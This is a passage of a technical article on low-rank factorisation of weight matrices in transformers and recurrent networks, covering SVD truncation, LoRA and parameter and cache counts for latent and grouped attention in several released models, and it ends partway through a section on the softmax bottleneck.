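# Low-rank factorisation of projection matrices in sequence models: cost, capacity and regularisation

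## What it means to factor a projection matrix

Low-rank factorisation shrinks a neural network by replacing one large matrix of learned numbers with the product of two thin matrices, which together hold fewer numbers and take less arithmetic to apply. The product can have no more independent directions than the thin matrices are wide. This limit can make the model less accurate, but it may help when training data are scarce, because a model with fewer free numbers has less room to memorise its examples.

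Low-rank factorisation can be used in many parts of a sequence model, a network that reads or generates sequences such as text. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and predicts each token from the ones before it. Nearly all of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are in projections, which are learned matrices that map one vector to another of the same or a different size.

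### The projections of a sequence model

The first matrix is the input embedding, which has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary and d columns. The hidden size d is the length of the vector that represents each token inside the model. The model embeds a token by looking up its row.

A transformer, the design behind current large language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block begins with attention, which mixes information between positions in the text. Query and key projections turn each token's vector into a query and a key, and the inner product of one token's query with another's key sets the weight between them. A value projection produces the vectors that attention averages with those weights, and an output projection maps the averages back to the hidden size. Attention usually splits this work among several heads, each with a narrow slice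 of the query, key and value matrices, so costs per head must be counted separately. After attention, a feed-forward layer projects each vector to a larger size, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and projects the result back to the hidden size.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, list four matrices in attention and two in the feed-forward layer, whose inner width they take to be 4d. Fontanari, Rulli and colleagues (2026), in *LRCC*, count seven per block in the language model Llama-2-7B, which has an extra gate matrix in the feed-forward layer. After the last block, the output layer, a V × d matrix, maps the final vector to one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model turns those scores into probabilities.

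Recurrent networks, an older design, keep a running state hₜ instead. At step t they compute hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ), where f is a nonlinear function. The same square recurrent matrix W multiplies the previous state at every token, and U multiplies the new input xₜ.

In their ordinary form all of these are dense matrices, meaning that every entry is a free parameter.

### Rank, factors and singular values

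Let W be a projection matrix with m rows and n columns that maps an input x of length n to an output Wx of length m. Its rank r is the dimension of the subspace formed by all possible outputs, and n − r independent input directions have no effect on the output. The rank cannot exceed the smaller of m and n, and a matrix that reaches this maximum has full rank.

To factor an m × n matrix W is to write it as W = ABᵀ, where A is m × r and B is n × r. Bᵀ maps the input to r numbers, and A maps those numbers to the output, so W has rank at most r. Conversely, any W of rank r can be factored this way, because all its columns are linear combinations of r independent ones. Those r columns form A, and the coefficients form Bᵀ.

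The cap on rank is visible in trained weights. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of building a weight matrix from smaller pieces. In its low-rank models, the singular values of a query projection and a feed-forward projection drop sharply after the chosen rank. Matrices built in the same study from Kronecker products, another parameter-saving construction, kept all 768 singular values, so a small parameter count does not imply a low rank. A higher rank does not guarantee a better model either, since the plain low-rank version had a lower validation loss than one of the constructions that reached full rank.

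Singular values measure how much of a matrix lies in each direction. Every W is a sum of the form

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors on the input side, the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors on the output side, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are stretching factors. An input along vᵢ comes out along uᵢ, stretched by σᵢ. The number of singular values above zero is the rank. This sum is the singular value decomposition, or SVD, and keeping only its r largest terms gives the truncated SVD.

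Among all matrices of rank r or less, the truncated SVD is the closest to W. Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, solved this problem for the Frobenius norm, where distance is the root of the summed squared differences between entries. The result also holds for the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. In that norm, the error equals the largest singular value that the truncation drops (*Optimal low-rank matrix approximation*, 2018).

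In the spectral norm, no rank-r matrix is closer to W than its truncated SVD. Any matrix C of rank r sends an (n − r)-dimensional space of inputs to zero, and the top r + 1 input directions of W span a space of r + 1 dimensions. The two dimensions add up to more than n, so the spaces share some unit vector w. Since Cw = 0, (W − C)w equals Ww, and its length is at least σᵣ₊₁ because w lies in the span of the top r + 1 directions. The spectral norm of W − C is therefore at least σᵣ₊₁, which is exactly the error of the truncated SVD.

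The error of the closest low-rank approximation depends on how fast the singular values fall. If they are 10, 5 and 1, dropping the last leaves a Frobenius error of about 9% of the matrix's norm. If all three are 6, dropping one leaves an error of about 58%, and no rank-2 approximation has a smaller error.

### Parameters, arithmetic and the break-even rank

A dense W holds mn parameters, and multiplying one vector by it takes mn multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition). The two factors hold rm + rn = r(m + n) parameters. Computing Bᵀx takes rn multiply-adds and applying A takes rm more, for a total of r(m + n). *BALF* (2025), on compressing trained networks, notes that the order of multiplication affects the cost but not the result. Multiplying A by Bᵀ first would rebuild the dense matrix and lose the saving. Fontanari and colleagues write the same arithmetic costs with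 a factor of two because they count the multiplication and the addition separately.

Factoring saves something only if r(m + n) < mn, that is, if r lies below the break-even rank

r* = mn / (m + n).

Factoring a square n × n matrix saves parameters only if the rank is below n/2. At rank 3n/4, the factors have 50% more parameters than the matrix they replace. For a feed-forward projection between d and 4d, the break-even rank is 0.8d, and as one side grows very long, it approaches the length of the short side. Long, narrow matrices can therefore keep a larger share of their full rank and still save parameters.

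Factoring a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix to save 10% of its parameters requires reducing the inner width to 1,843, which discards 55% of the possible directions. Fontanari and colleagues compared five ways of truncating Llama-2-7B, whose hidden size is 4,096, to 90% of its parameters. Perplexity on a test set of Wikipedia text (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) rose from 5.49 to between 7.27 and 7.33.

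The vocabulary projections are the long, narrow case. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained small language models with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens and a hidden size of 384. The costs of one such matrix are:

| Form of the 32,768 × 384 matrix | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Dense | 12,582,912 (12.58M) |
| Factored, r = 192 | 6,291,456 + 73,728 (6.29M + 0.07M) |
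| Factored, r = 379 | 12,564,608 |
| Factored, r = 380 | 12,597,760 |

The break-even rank, above which factoring no longer saves parameters, is about 380. This is nearly the full hidden size and falls between the last two rows of the table. At r = 192, almost all the remaining parameters are in the tall factor, which still needs a row for every token; the small 192 × 384 factor has only about 74,000. Halving the inner width therefore nearly halves the matrix's parameter count. Their models have separate input and output matrices, and factoring both reduced the total from 25.2M parameters to 12.7M.

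Factoring adds arithmetic at the input embedding and saves it at the output layer. A dense embedding only looks up a row, which involves no multiplication, while a factored one looks up a row of length 192 and then multiplies it by the small factor. The output layer multiplies its input by a full matrix whenever the model scores the whole vocabulary, and there factoring cuts the multiply-adds from 12.58M to 6.37M. Gülbahar and colleagues count 15.97M parameters used to compute each token in the dense version and 16.12M in the factored one. Their count doesn't reflect the saving at the output layer because, by convention, it leaves out the large vocabulary matrices. It rises by about 0.15M because it includes the two small factors.

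### Degrees of freedom

A factorisation has more parameters than it has ways to change the matrix. Let M be any invertible r × r matrix, and replace A with AM and B with BM⁻ᵀ, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M's inverse. Then

(AM)(BM⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = A M M⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ.

The factors are different and the projection is the same. M has r² free entries, so r² of the r(m + n) parameters are redundant, which leaves

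r(m + n) − r² = r(m + n − r)

degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways in which a rank-r matrix can vary. In the simplest case M only rescales, making A larger and B smaller by the same factor, a freedom that Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining*, link to unstable training.

Two other counts give the same number. *Algebraic Variety Models for High-Rank Matrix Completion* (2017) counts by columns. The r independent columns of length m take mr numbers, and each of the remaining n − r columns takes r coefficients to express in terms of them, so the total is mr + r(n − r). *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) counts the free numbers in the SVD of a square n × n matrix. There are r singular values, and each of the two sets of r perpendicular unit vectors has nr − r(r + 1)/2 free numbers, because the length and perpendicularity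 conditions remove r(r + 1)/2. The total is (2n − r)r, which is the general formula with m = n.

The number of degrees of freedom also equals mn − (m − r)(n − r), so a rank limit removes (m − r)(n − r) degrees of freedom from the dense matrix, and removes none only at full rank. The parameter count, however, exceeds the dense count above the break-even rank. A square factorisation with r = n/2 has exactly as many parameters as the dense matrix but only 75% of its degrees of freedom. At r = 3n/4 it has 150% of the parameters and still only 94% of the degrees of freedom. Any statement about a factored layer's capacity, meaning how much it can fit, therefore has to specify whether it counts parameters or degrees of freedom. For the vocabulary matrix at r = 192 the choice hardly matters, because the two counts differ by only 192² = 36,864 out of 6.37M.

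*FlexRank* (Zaccone, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2026) uses this redundancy by choosing M as the inverse of the top r × r block of A. That block becomes the identity matrix in the new factor AM, so it needs neither storage nor multiplication, because the first r outputs are copies of the r numbers in the middle. This reduces both the stored numbers and the multiplications per input vector from r(m + n) to r(m + n − r), which is below mn for every r under the smaller of m and n. A finished model can therefore avoid the break-even rank of the plain two-factor form with one matrix inversion per layer. The gain on real hardware depends on size. Zaccone and colleagues found that running times came close to the theoretical counts for large matrices and long sequences, where arithmetic is the bottleneck.

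### Four procedures that look alike

Papers on low-rank methods use the same pair of thin matrices for different purposes. In the table, σ( ) is a nonlinear function and W₀ is an already trained matrix.

| Procedure | What the layer computes | What training adjusts | Rank of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring from the start | A(Bᵀx) | A and B | at most r |
| Truncating after training | A(Bᵀx) | W, before A and B exist | at most r |
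| Low-rank update (LoRA) | W₀x + A(Bᵀx) | A and B only | no cap from r |
| Nonlinearity between factors | A σ(Bᵀx) | A and B | no single matrix to rank |

A model factored from the start never has a dense W. Janson and colleagues train language models this way, factoring every matrix except the embeddings. The rank limit applies throughout training, so the model can be optimised for the best solution within it.

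Truncation takes a matrix trained without a rank limit and approximates it with one of lower rank r. *SLORR* (González-Martínez and Liu, 2026) computes the factors directly from the truncated SVD, with the square roots of the retained singular values in each factor. The product of the factors is the closest rank-r matrix in weight space, but it may not be the one that best preserves the layer's outputs, because a direction with a large singular value has no effect if real inputs have no component along it. Fontanari and colleagues therefore run sample text through the model and collect the layer's inputs as the rows of a matrix X, so that its outputs are XW. They take the SVD of XW instead of W, keep its r leading output directions as the columns of a matrix Vᵣ, and replace W with WVᵣVᵣᵀ. No other rank-r matrix reproduces those outputs with a smaller squared error. This guarantee applies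 only to each layer separately. When Zaccone and colleagues retrained the truncated layers of GPT-2 (a 2019 language model from OpenAI) one at a time, performance stayed poor, and it recovered only when they trained all the layers together.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adapts a trained model to a new task. Hu and colleagues freeze the original matrix W₀ and train an update to it, which is the product of two thin matrices. The update has low rank, but the adapted matrix typically keeps its full rank. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters and a hidden size of 12,288, they found that an update of rank one or two could be enough. A rank-4 update to one of its square matrices has 98,304 trainable parameters, against 151 million entries in W₀. After training, the product is added to W₀, so the layer needs the same memory and computation as before. GaLore, one of the methods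 that *ELAS* (2026) lists, instead projects the gradients into a low-rank subspace to save memory and leaves the weights at full rank.

A layer with a nonlinear function between the factors is no longer a matrix. It has no singular values to truncate, a general M no longer cancels between the factors, and the formula for degrees of freedom does not apply. *BOOST* (2025), on training low-rank language models efficiently, includes both a plain version that computes A(Bx) and one that passes Bx through SwiGLU, a gated nonlinear function, before applying A. The nonlinear version comes from *CoLA* (2025), which starts from the observation that plain factoring often noticeably reduces performance in pretraining. It still needs close to r(m + n) parameters and multiplications, and its outputs still lie in an r-dimensional subspace because A has only r columns. But it is in effect a small feed-forward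 network with a narrow middle, so its results are weak evidence about what a plain rank limit does.

*NOBLE* (2026) adds a thin nonlinear branch to an ordinary dense layer and trains both from scratch. It resembles LoRA in form, but the dense part is not frozen and the branch permanently adds parameters, so it doesn't cap the layer's rank or reduce its parameters or computation.

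## Parameter and operation counts, per attention head and in released models

An ordinary attention head is already a low-rank factorisation, even in a model that nobody has tried to compress. Let x and y be the vectors of two tokens, written as rows of length d. The head multiplies x by its query matrix W_Q and y by its key matrix W_K. Both matrices have size d × h, where h is the head size, the length of a query or key. The score between the tokens is an inner product, and moving the brackets puts a single matrix between x and y:

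(xW_Q)(yW_K)ᵀ = x(W_Q W_Kᵀ)yᵀ.

The product W_Q W_Kᵀ is a d × d matrix of rank at most h, the head size. In the notation ABᵀ, W_Q is A, W_K is B, and h is the inner width. Klein, Kusch and colleagues (2026), in *Tucker Attention*, treat this product as the object that a head learns. They treat the product of the value and output projections, also a d × d matrix of rank at most h, in the same way.

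### The cost of one head

At hidden size 768 and head size 128, a dense score matrix would have 768² = 589,824 parameters. The two factors have 2 × 768 × 128 = 196,608, a third as many. They would match the dense matrix's parameter count at a head size of 384.

The factors also reduce the computation needed to compare tokens. With a dense score matrix S, the model would compute xS once per token, using 589,824 multiply-adds, and then take an inner product of length 768 with every token it attends to. With the factors, it computes one query and one key per token, using 196,608 multiply-adds for both, and each inner product has length 128.

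| One head, d = 768, h = 128 | Dense score matrix | Two factors |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 589,824 | 196,608 |
| Multiply-adds per token | 589,824 | 196,608 |
| Multiply-adds per token pair | 768 | 128 |
| Total for 2,048 tokens | 2.82 billion | 0.67 billion |

In the last row, each token is assumed to attend to itself and all earlier tokens, which gives about 2.1 million pairs. The saving is threefold for very short texts, where most of the operations are in the projections, and approaches sixfold for long texts, where most are in the computations on pairs.

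As in any factorisation, some of these parameters are redundant, so the head has 180,224 degrees of freedom. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) compares heads by the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, because two heads with identical scores can have very different key matrices.

If a layer with hidden size 768 has six heads of size 128, each head is restricted to 128 directions, but the six query matrices set side by side form a 768 × 768 matrix that can have full rank. Klein and colleagues show that standard attention stores the heads in the fewest parameters if the stack of score matrices has no low-rank structure across heads. If the heads overlap, some of the parameters are redundant, and the designs below exploit that overlap in different ways.

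### Four ways to shrink keys and values

Most of these designs compress the keys and values but not the queries, because the model has to store keys and values. When a language model generates text one token at a time, it uses each new token's query only once, but it compares that query with the keys of all earlier tokens and uses the resulting weights to average their values. The model therefore keeps old keys and values in memory, in the key–value cache, which grows in every layer with each new token.

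O'Neill and colleagues use six heads of size 128 and hidden size 768 in their smallest models. Standard attention gives each head its own key and value matrices, which hold 2 × 6 × 768 × 128 = 1,179,648 parameters per layer. The key-value cache stores 2 × 6 × 128 = 1,536 numbers per token per layer.

In multi-query attention, all six heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, and differ only in their queries and output projections. In grouped-query attention, each group of heads shares one key matrix and one value matrix, so a model with three groups stores three keys and three values per token.

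Latent attention factors the key and value projections. One 768 × 128 matrix compresses each token's vector to a latent vector of 128 numbers, and each head has two small matrices that expand the latent vector into its key and its value. The compressing matrix and the two sets of expanding matrices hold 98,304 parameters each, or 294,912 together. The cache has to store only the latent vector.

O'Neill and colleagues propose a design with a shared part and a separate low-rank correction for each head. Head number i uses the key matrix

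W_K,i = W_shared + U_i B_iᵀ,

where W_shared is a dense 768 × 128 matrix, U_i is 768 × r and B_i is 128 × r. The value matrix has the same form. The model caches one shared key and one shared value per token, plus r numbers per head for each of the two corrections. At r = 0 the design is multi-query attention, and a larger r gives the heads more independence. The keys and values hold

2 × 768 × 128 + 2 × 6 × r × (768 + 128)

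parameters, or 691,200 at r = 46, the rank that O'Neill and colleagues chose at this size.

| Design, six heads of size 128 | Key and value parameters | Rank limit on all keys together | Cached numbers per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,179,648 | 768 | 1,536 |
| Grouped-query, three groups | 589,824 | 384 | 768 |
| Multi-query | 196,608 | 128 | 256 |
| Latent, width 128 | 294,912 | 128 | 128 |
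| Shared plus residual, r = 46 | 691,200 | 404 | 808 |
| Shared plus residual, r = 128 | 1,572,864 | 768 | 1,792 |

The third column treats the six key matrices as one 768 × 768 matrix. Multi-query attention and latent attention have the same limit of 128 directions, but in multi-query attention all heads share the same key, while in latent attention each head expands the same 128 numbers in its own way. Latent attention also draws the keys and values from one vector, which halves the cache again.

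At residual rank 128, the factored design has a third more parameters than the standard one and a cache that is a sixth larger. Its parameter count exceeds the standard from rank 92 and its cache size from rank 107, so from rank 92 to 106 a model would save memory during generation but have more parameters. An appendix of *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* lists rank 64 with a cache of 52.6% of the standard size, but rank 64 needs 1,024 numbers per token, which is 66.7%. The 52.6% figure matches rank 46, which appears in the paper's configuration table.

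The model could store 768 numbers instead of 808 by caching the hidden vector that enters the layer and computing the keys and values from it. However, each comparison between a query and a stored token would then need 768 multiply-adds per head instead of 128.

*Latent Multi-Head Attention for Small Language Models* (Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) defines latent attention with a separate low-rank factorisation for the key and value of each head. The cache therefore grows with the number of heads. With six heads and a latent width of 64, it holds 768 numbers per token, six times as many as a single shared latent of width 128. Results for "latent attention" therefore depend on which of these two designs a paper uses.

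Shrinking the keys and values leaves half of the layer's parameters in place, because the query and output projections hold 589,824 parameters each at this size. Multi-query attention removes 83% of the key and value parameters but only 42% of the parameters in the whole attention layer. Latent attention can also compress the queries. With 128-wide latents for the queries and for the keys and values, the layer falls from 2.36 million parameters to 1.08 million, more than half of which are in the dense output projection.

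Klein and colleagues' own design also compresses the output projection. They stack the score matrices of all heads into a three-dimensional array and use a Tucker decomposition to factor it into a small core array and one thin matrix per dimension. They factor a second array, for the values and outputs, in the same way. By their formula, a layer with 128-wide factors and six heads, compressed to four along the head dimension, would hold 426,032 parameters, 18% of the standard count. They trained GPT-2 with comparable ranks and reported validation losses close to those of the other compressed designs.

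### The extra work of rebuilding keys

A compressed cache doesn't store the keys and values themselves, so the model has to do extra work at each step, and the amount depends on the order of the multiplications. When the model generates a token with 2,048 tokens already in the cache, standard attention uses 1,536 multiply-adds per cached token, half to compute scores and half to average values, or 3.1 million in total.

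Latent attention could expand every cached latent into six keys and six values. Each expansion is a product with a 128 × 128 matrix, so this would take 196,608 multiply-adds per cached token and 403 million in all, 128 times the cost of the attention itself. The model can avoid this by moving the query instead. The score of query q against a key that the matrix W_up expands from the latent z is

q(zW_up)ᵀ = (qW_upᵀ)zᵀ.

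The model therefore multiplies the query once by W_upᵀ and compares the result directly with the stored latents. It also averages the latents directly and expands only the average into a value. The extra work is 196,608 multiply-adds for the whole step, regardless of how many tokens are in the cache.

With the same reordering, the shared-plus-residual design still needs extra computation for every cached token, because each head must also compare r = 46 residual numbers for its key and average 46 for its value. This adds 552 multiply-adds per cached token and a fixed 70,656 per step, about 1.2 million in all, or 38% on top of standard attention. O'Neill and colleagues rank the two designs the other way in their table, with an overhead that grows with the cache for latent attention and none for their own design. They count the full expansion for latent attention but leave out the residual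 comparisons in their own design, which they estimate in the main text at about r/h of the computation in standard attention.

Storing the latent makes the cache smaller, but when the latent is wider than a head, moving the query into the latent space increases the arithmetic on every stored token. In DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that DeepSeek released in December 2024, the heads have size 128 and the latent has width 512, so each dot product between a query and a stored token is four times as long.

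Many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. This makes the multiplication order with fewer operations harder to use. The rotation comes after the expansion and differs for each cached token, so no single query mapped into the latent space works for all of them. DeepSeek's models store a separate 64-wide rotary key for each token and leave the latent part unrotated. Klein and colleagues rotate the latent vectors instead, which makes the separate key unnecessary.

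O'Neill and colleagues state that their design needs no such change, because the rotation can act separately on the shared part and on the stored residuals. For the residuals, this requires that rotating the r stored numbers and then multiplying by Bᵀ gives the same result as multiplying first and then rotating, which is not true for a general learned matrix B. The order that takes less compute is still exact for the values, which are not rotated, but with rotary positions the residual part of the keys needs either rebuilding or a different position scheme.

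Measured running times improve less than the cache sizes suggest. Klein and colleagues timed a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 4,096 cached tokens on one GPU. Latent attention of width 128, with separate latents for keys and values, cut the cache to a sixteenth of its size but the time per token only from 1.379 to 1.341 milliseconds. They describe their code as unoptimised. The smaller cache helped more when Mehta and colleagues served many sequences at once. As the batch grew from one sequence to 32, standard attention slowed from 210 to 170 tokens per second, while latent attention with quarter-width latents sped up from 145 to 186. The extra multiplications in latent attention outweighed its savings in memory traffic at a batch of one, but not at 32.

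### Ranks in released models

DeepSeek-V3 has a hidden size of 7,168 and 128 heads of size 128, so its queries have a combined width of 16,384. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a latent width of 512 for keys and values and 1,536 for queries. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the shapes of the factors, which determine the parameter counts. The hidden size and the number of heads determine the size of the output projection.

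| Matrix in one DeepSeek-V3 attention layer | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query, compressing | 7,168 × 1,536 | 11.0M |
| Query, expanding | 1,536 × 16,384 | 25.2M |
| Rotary query, expanding | 1,536 × 8,192 | 12.6M |
| Key and value, compressing | 7,168 × 512 | 3.7M |
| Key, expanding | 512 × 16,384 | 8.4M |
| Value, expanding | 512 × 16,384 | 8.4M |
| Output, dense | 16,384 × 7,168 | 117.4M |

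Dense key and value matrices would have 235 million parameters, compared with 20.4 million in factored form. Factoring a 7,168 × 16,384 matrix saves parameters at ranks below about 4,986, roughly ten times the latent width of 512. The cache holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer, whereas separate keys and values for 128 heads would take 32,768.

With everything else factored, the output projection holds 63% of the layer's parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the next generation of these models, identifies this projection as a substantial computational burden and replaces it with a grouped version. The model splits the heads' outputs into groups, projects each group separately to a shorter vector, joins the short vectors, and maps the result to the hidden size with one more matrix. The September 2026 model that *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes uses eight groups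 of width 1,024 and a hidden size of 5,120. The joined vector has 8,192 numbers, more than the hidden size, so the grouping doesn't prevent the projection from having full rank. It saves parameters if the heads' joined output is longer than 10,240 numbers, that is, for more than 20 heads of size 512.

DeepSeek-V4 also removes the step that rebuilds keys. All heads share one stored vector, as in multi-query attention, and use it as both key and value. The queries are as long as this vector, so the heads compare them with it directly, without expanding matrices for keys or values. The queries still come from a factored projection, with an inner width of 1,024 in the smaller Flash model and 1,536 in the larger Pro model.

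By 2026, lowering the rank of the key and value projection was only one of several ways to shrink the cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists three savings that multiply: smaller entries, one entry for several tokens, and layers that reuse the entries of other layers. Each stored vector holds 512 four-bit numbers, plus an eight-bit scale for every 16 numbers, and takes 288 bytes. Across all 40 layers, the part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, or about three such vectors. DeepSeek-V3 stored 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers.

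Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses latent attention in only 24 of its 93 layers, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, which keeps a recurrent state of fixed size instead of a cache that grows with the text. For the latent layers, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* gives the same inner widths as in DeepSeek-V3, 1,536 for queries and 512 for keys and values. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that in November 2026 Moonshot AI replaced these 24 layers in K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, with a gated version of DeepSeek's sparse attention.

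The small October 2026 research model in *Multi-View Latent MoE* (2026) has a hidden size of 1,024 and also uses an inner width of 512, both for queries and for keys and values.

| Model | Hidden size | Query inner width | Key–value width | Key–value width as a share of hidden size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 7,168 | 1,536 | 512 | 7% |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7,168 | 1,536 | 512 | 7% |
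| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | 5,120 | 1,280 | 512 | 10% |
| *Multi-View Latent MoE*, October 2026 | 1,024 | 512 | 512 | 50% |

The key–value width is 512 in all four models, although their hidden sizes vary sevenfold. The three large models use a greater width for queries. Models cache keys and values but not queries, so a wider query factor adds parameters and arithmetic but no cache memory.

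Latent attention is common but not universal among recent open models. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters that uses latent attention with 64 heads. Alibaba's Qwen models instead share keys and values between query heads. In the configurations that *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) lists, Qwen3 8B has 32 query heads and eight key–value heads of size 128, so it caches 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. The newer Qwen3.8 Flash-Next has 24 query heads and two key–value heads of size 256, so it caches 1,024 numbers per token, and it does this in only 12 of its 48 layers. Its keys can together span at most 512 directions, the same number as in the latent models above.

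Low-rank projections also appear in layers without attention heads. Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023), a recurrent design with hidden size d, keeps a running state for each of 2d channels and computes a step size for each channel from the current token. This step size sets how strongly the token changes the state. A dense projection from 2d channels to 2d step sizes would be as large as any matrix in the layer, so Mamba factors it, with a default inner width of d/16. At d = 768, the inner width is 48, about 3% of the channel count, and the two factors hold 147,456 parameters instead of 2.36 million.

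Kimi K3 also uses a shared narrow vector in its feed-forward layers. It is a mixture-of-experts model: each layer has 896 feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. The experts work on a vector of length 3,584, half the hidden size. This halves the size of every expert matrix that would otherwise have the hidden size as one of its dimensions, and the layer compresses the vector once for all the experts.

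### Why the vocabulary matrix dominates small models

When the other projection matrices in an attention layer are factored, the one left dense holds most of the layer's parameters, as the output projection does in DeepSeek-V3. In small language models, the vocabulary matrix is usually the largest even before any factoring, because its size grows linearly with model width while the sizes of the other weight matrices grow roughly quadratically.

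The vocabulary matrix has V × d entries. With a fixed vocabulary, halving the hidden size halves it. The matrices in a transformer block have the hidden size, or a multiple of it, on both sides, so halving the hidden size leaves a quarter of their parameters. A standard block has four d × d matrices in attention and two d × 4d matrices in the feed-forward layer, 12d² in all. For a model of L blocks with one vocabulary matrix, the share of the parameters in that matrix is

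Vd / (Vd + 12Ld²) = V / (V + 12Ld).

The vocabulary matrix holds more than half of the parameters if the hidden size d is smaller than V/(12L), where V is the vocabulary size and L is the number of blocks. With a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens and 12 blocks, this threshold is about 1,820. At hidden size 768, the vocabulary matrix has 201 million parameters and the blocks have 85 million, so the matrix has 70% of the total.

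Google's Gemma 3 models show this across a hundredfold range of sizes, because they all use the same vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the counts for the four larger models, and *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025) gives the count for the smallest.

| Gemma 3 model | Vocabulary parameters | Other language-model parameters | Vocabulary share |
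|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 170M | 100M | 63% |
| 1B | 302M | 698M | 30% |
| 4B | 675M | 3,209M | 17% |
| 12B | 1,012M | 10,759M | 9% |
| 27B | 1,416M | 25,600M | 5% |

The table leaves out the 417 million parameters of the image encoder in the three largest models. From the 1B model to the 27B model, the vocabulary parameters grow 4.7-fold and all other parameters grow 37-fold. Quadratic growth with model width would give a 22-fold increase, and the rest comes mainly from adding blocks.

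Google kept the large vocabulary in the 270M model on purpose. Lacombe and Kenealy argue that it lets the model handle specific and rare tokens, which makes it a better base for adapting to particular domains and languages. A smaller vocabulary would cut the same parameters but lose that coverage, whereas a factored matrix keeps a shorter row for every token. The table describes only Gemma 3, because Gemma 4, the next generation, adds embeddings for each layer (Raschka, *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*).

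In very large models, the vocabulary matrix holds only a small share of the parameters. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and a hidden size of 7,168, so one vocabulary matrix holds about 1.15 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or 0.04%.

Large models can still have a large share of their parameters in long, narrow tables if their designers add such tables for other purposes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a component called Engram that looks up stored vectors for sequences of two, three or four tokens. Its 48 tables each have about 16 million rows of 256 numbers. Together they hold 196 billion parameters, and the rest of the model has 552 billion. Reading a row takes no multiplication, as with an ordinary embedding, so these parameters use memory but add very little arithmetic.

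The counts for the 270M Gemma model allow a simple calculation of what factoring could save. Google has not released a factored version, and the calculation gives parameters only. Dividing 170 million by a vocabulary of 262,144 gives a hidden size near 640, allowing for rounding in the published figure. The costs for one matrix of that size are:

| Form of the 262,144 × 640 matrix | Parameters |
|---|---|
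| Dense | 167.8M |
| Factored, r = 128 | 33.55M + 0.08M = 33.6M |

Factorisation would save 134 million parameters, shrinking the model from about 270 million to about 136 million. The vocabulary's share of the parameters would fall from 63% to a quarter. The factored matrix keeps 128 of 640 directions, and the effect on accuracy has to be measured in training experiments.

Gemma's parameter total is too small for two vocabulary matrices, so one matrix serves as both the input embedding and the output layer. In the 270M model, the dense output layer takes 168 million multiply-adds each time it scores the whole vocabulary, while the projections in the blocks take roughly 100 million per token. Factoring at r = 128 would cut the output layer to 33.6 million. The saving mostly affects generation, because the model needs scores only for the last token when it reads a prompt.

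Using the same rank of 128 in the 27B model would remove about 1.38 billion parameters, ten times as many as in the 270M model but only 5% of the 27B model's total.

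## Proofs about what a rank limit rules out

Factoring the vocabulary matrix of the 270M Gemma model at rank 128 would halve the model's size but also shrink the set of predictions it can make. Theorems published between 2017 and 2021 show what a narrow matrix makes impossible at the output layer, in an attention head and at the input embedding. Most concern exact equality, so they don't establish how much accuracy a model loses when it can only approximate the target.

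### The softmax bottleneck

For each context, meaning the tokens read so far, the V × d output layer W turns the model's final vector into V scores, or logits. The softmax function turns these into probabilities. If token j has score sⱼ, its probability is

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(sₖ) over the whole vocabulary.

Take N different contexts and stack their final vectors as the rows of an N × d matrix F. The scores form the N × V matrix FWᵀ, which has rank at most d. Taking logarithms gives log pⱼ = sⱼ − log Z. Since Z depends on the context but not on the token, normalising subtracts the same number from every entry in a row. The full table of log-probabilities is therefore

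log P = FWᵀ − z1ᵀ,

where z lists the N values of log Z and 1 is a column of V ones. The matrix z1ᵀ has rank one, so log P has rank at most d + 1. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, analysed this limit and gave it its name.

The bound holds for any network below the output layer, however large. If the output layer is a factorisation with inner width r, r takes the place of d. With r = 128, the maximum rank of the 270M Gemma model's log-probabilities would fall from 641 to 129. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds the resulting low-rank structure in a model's scores over whole sequences of tokens, without using the weights.

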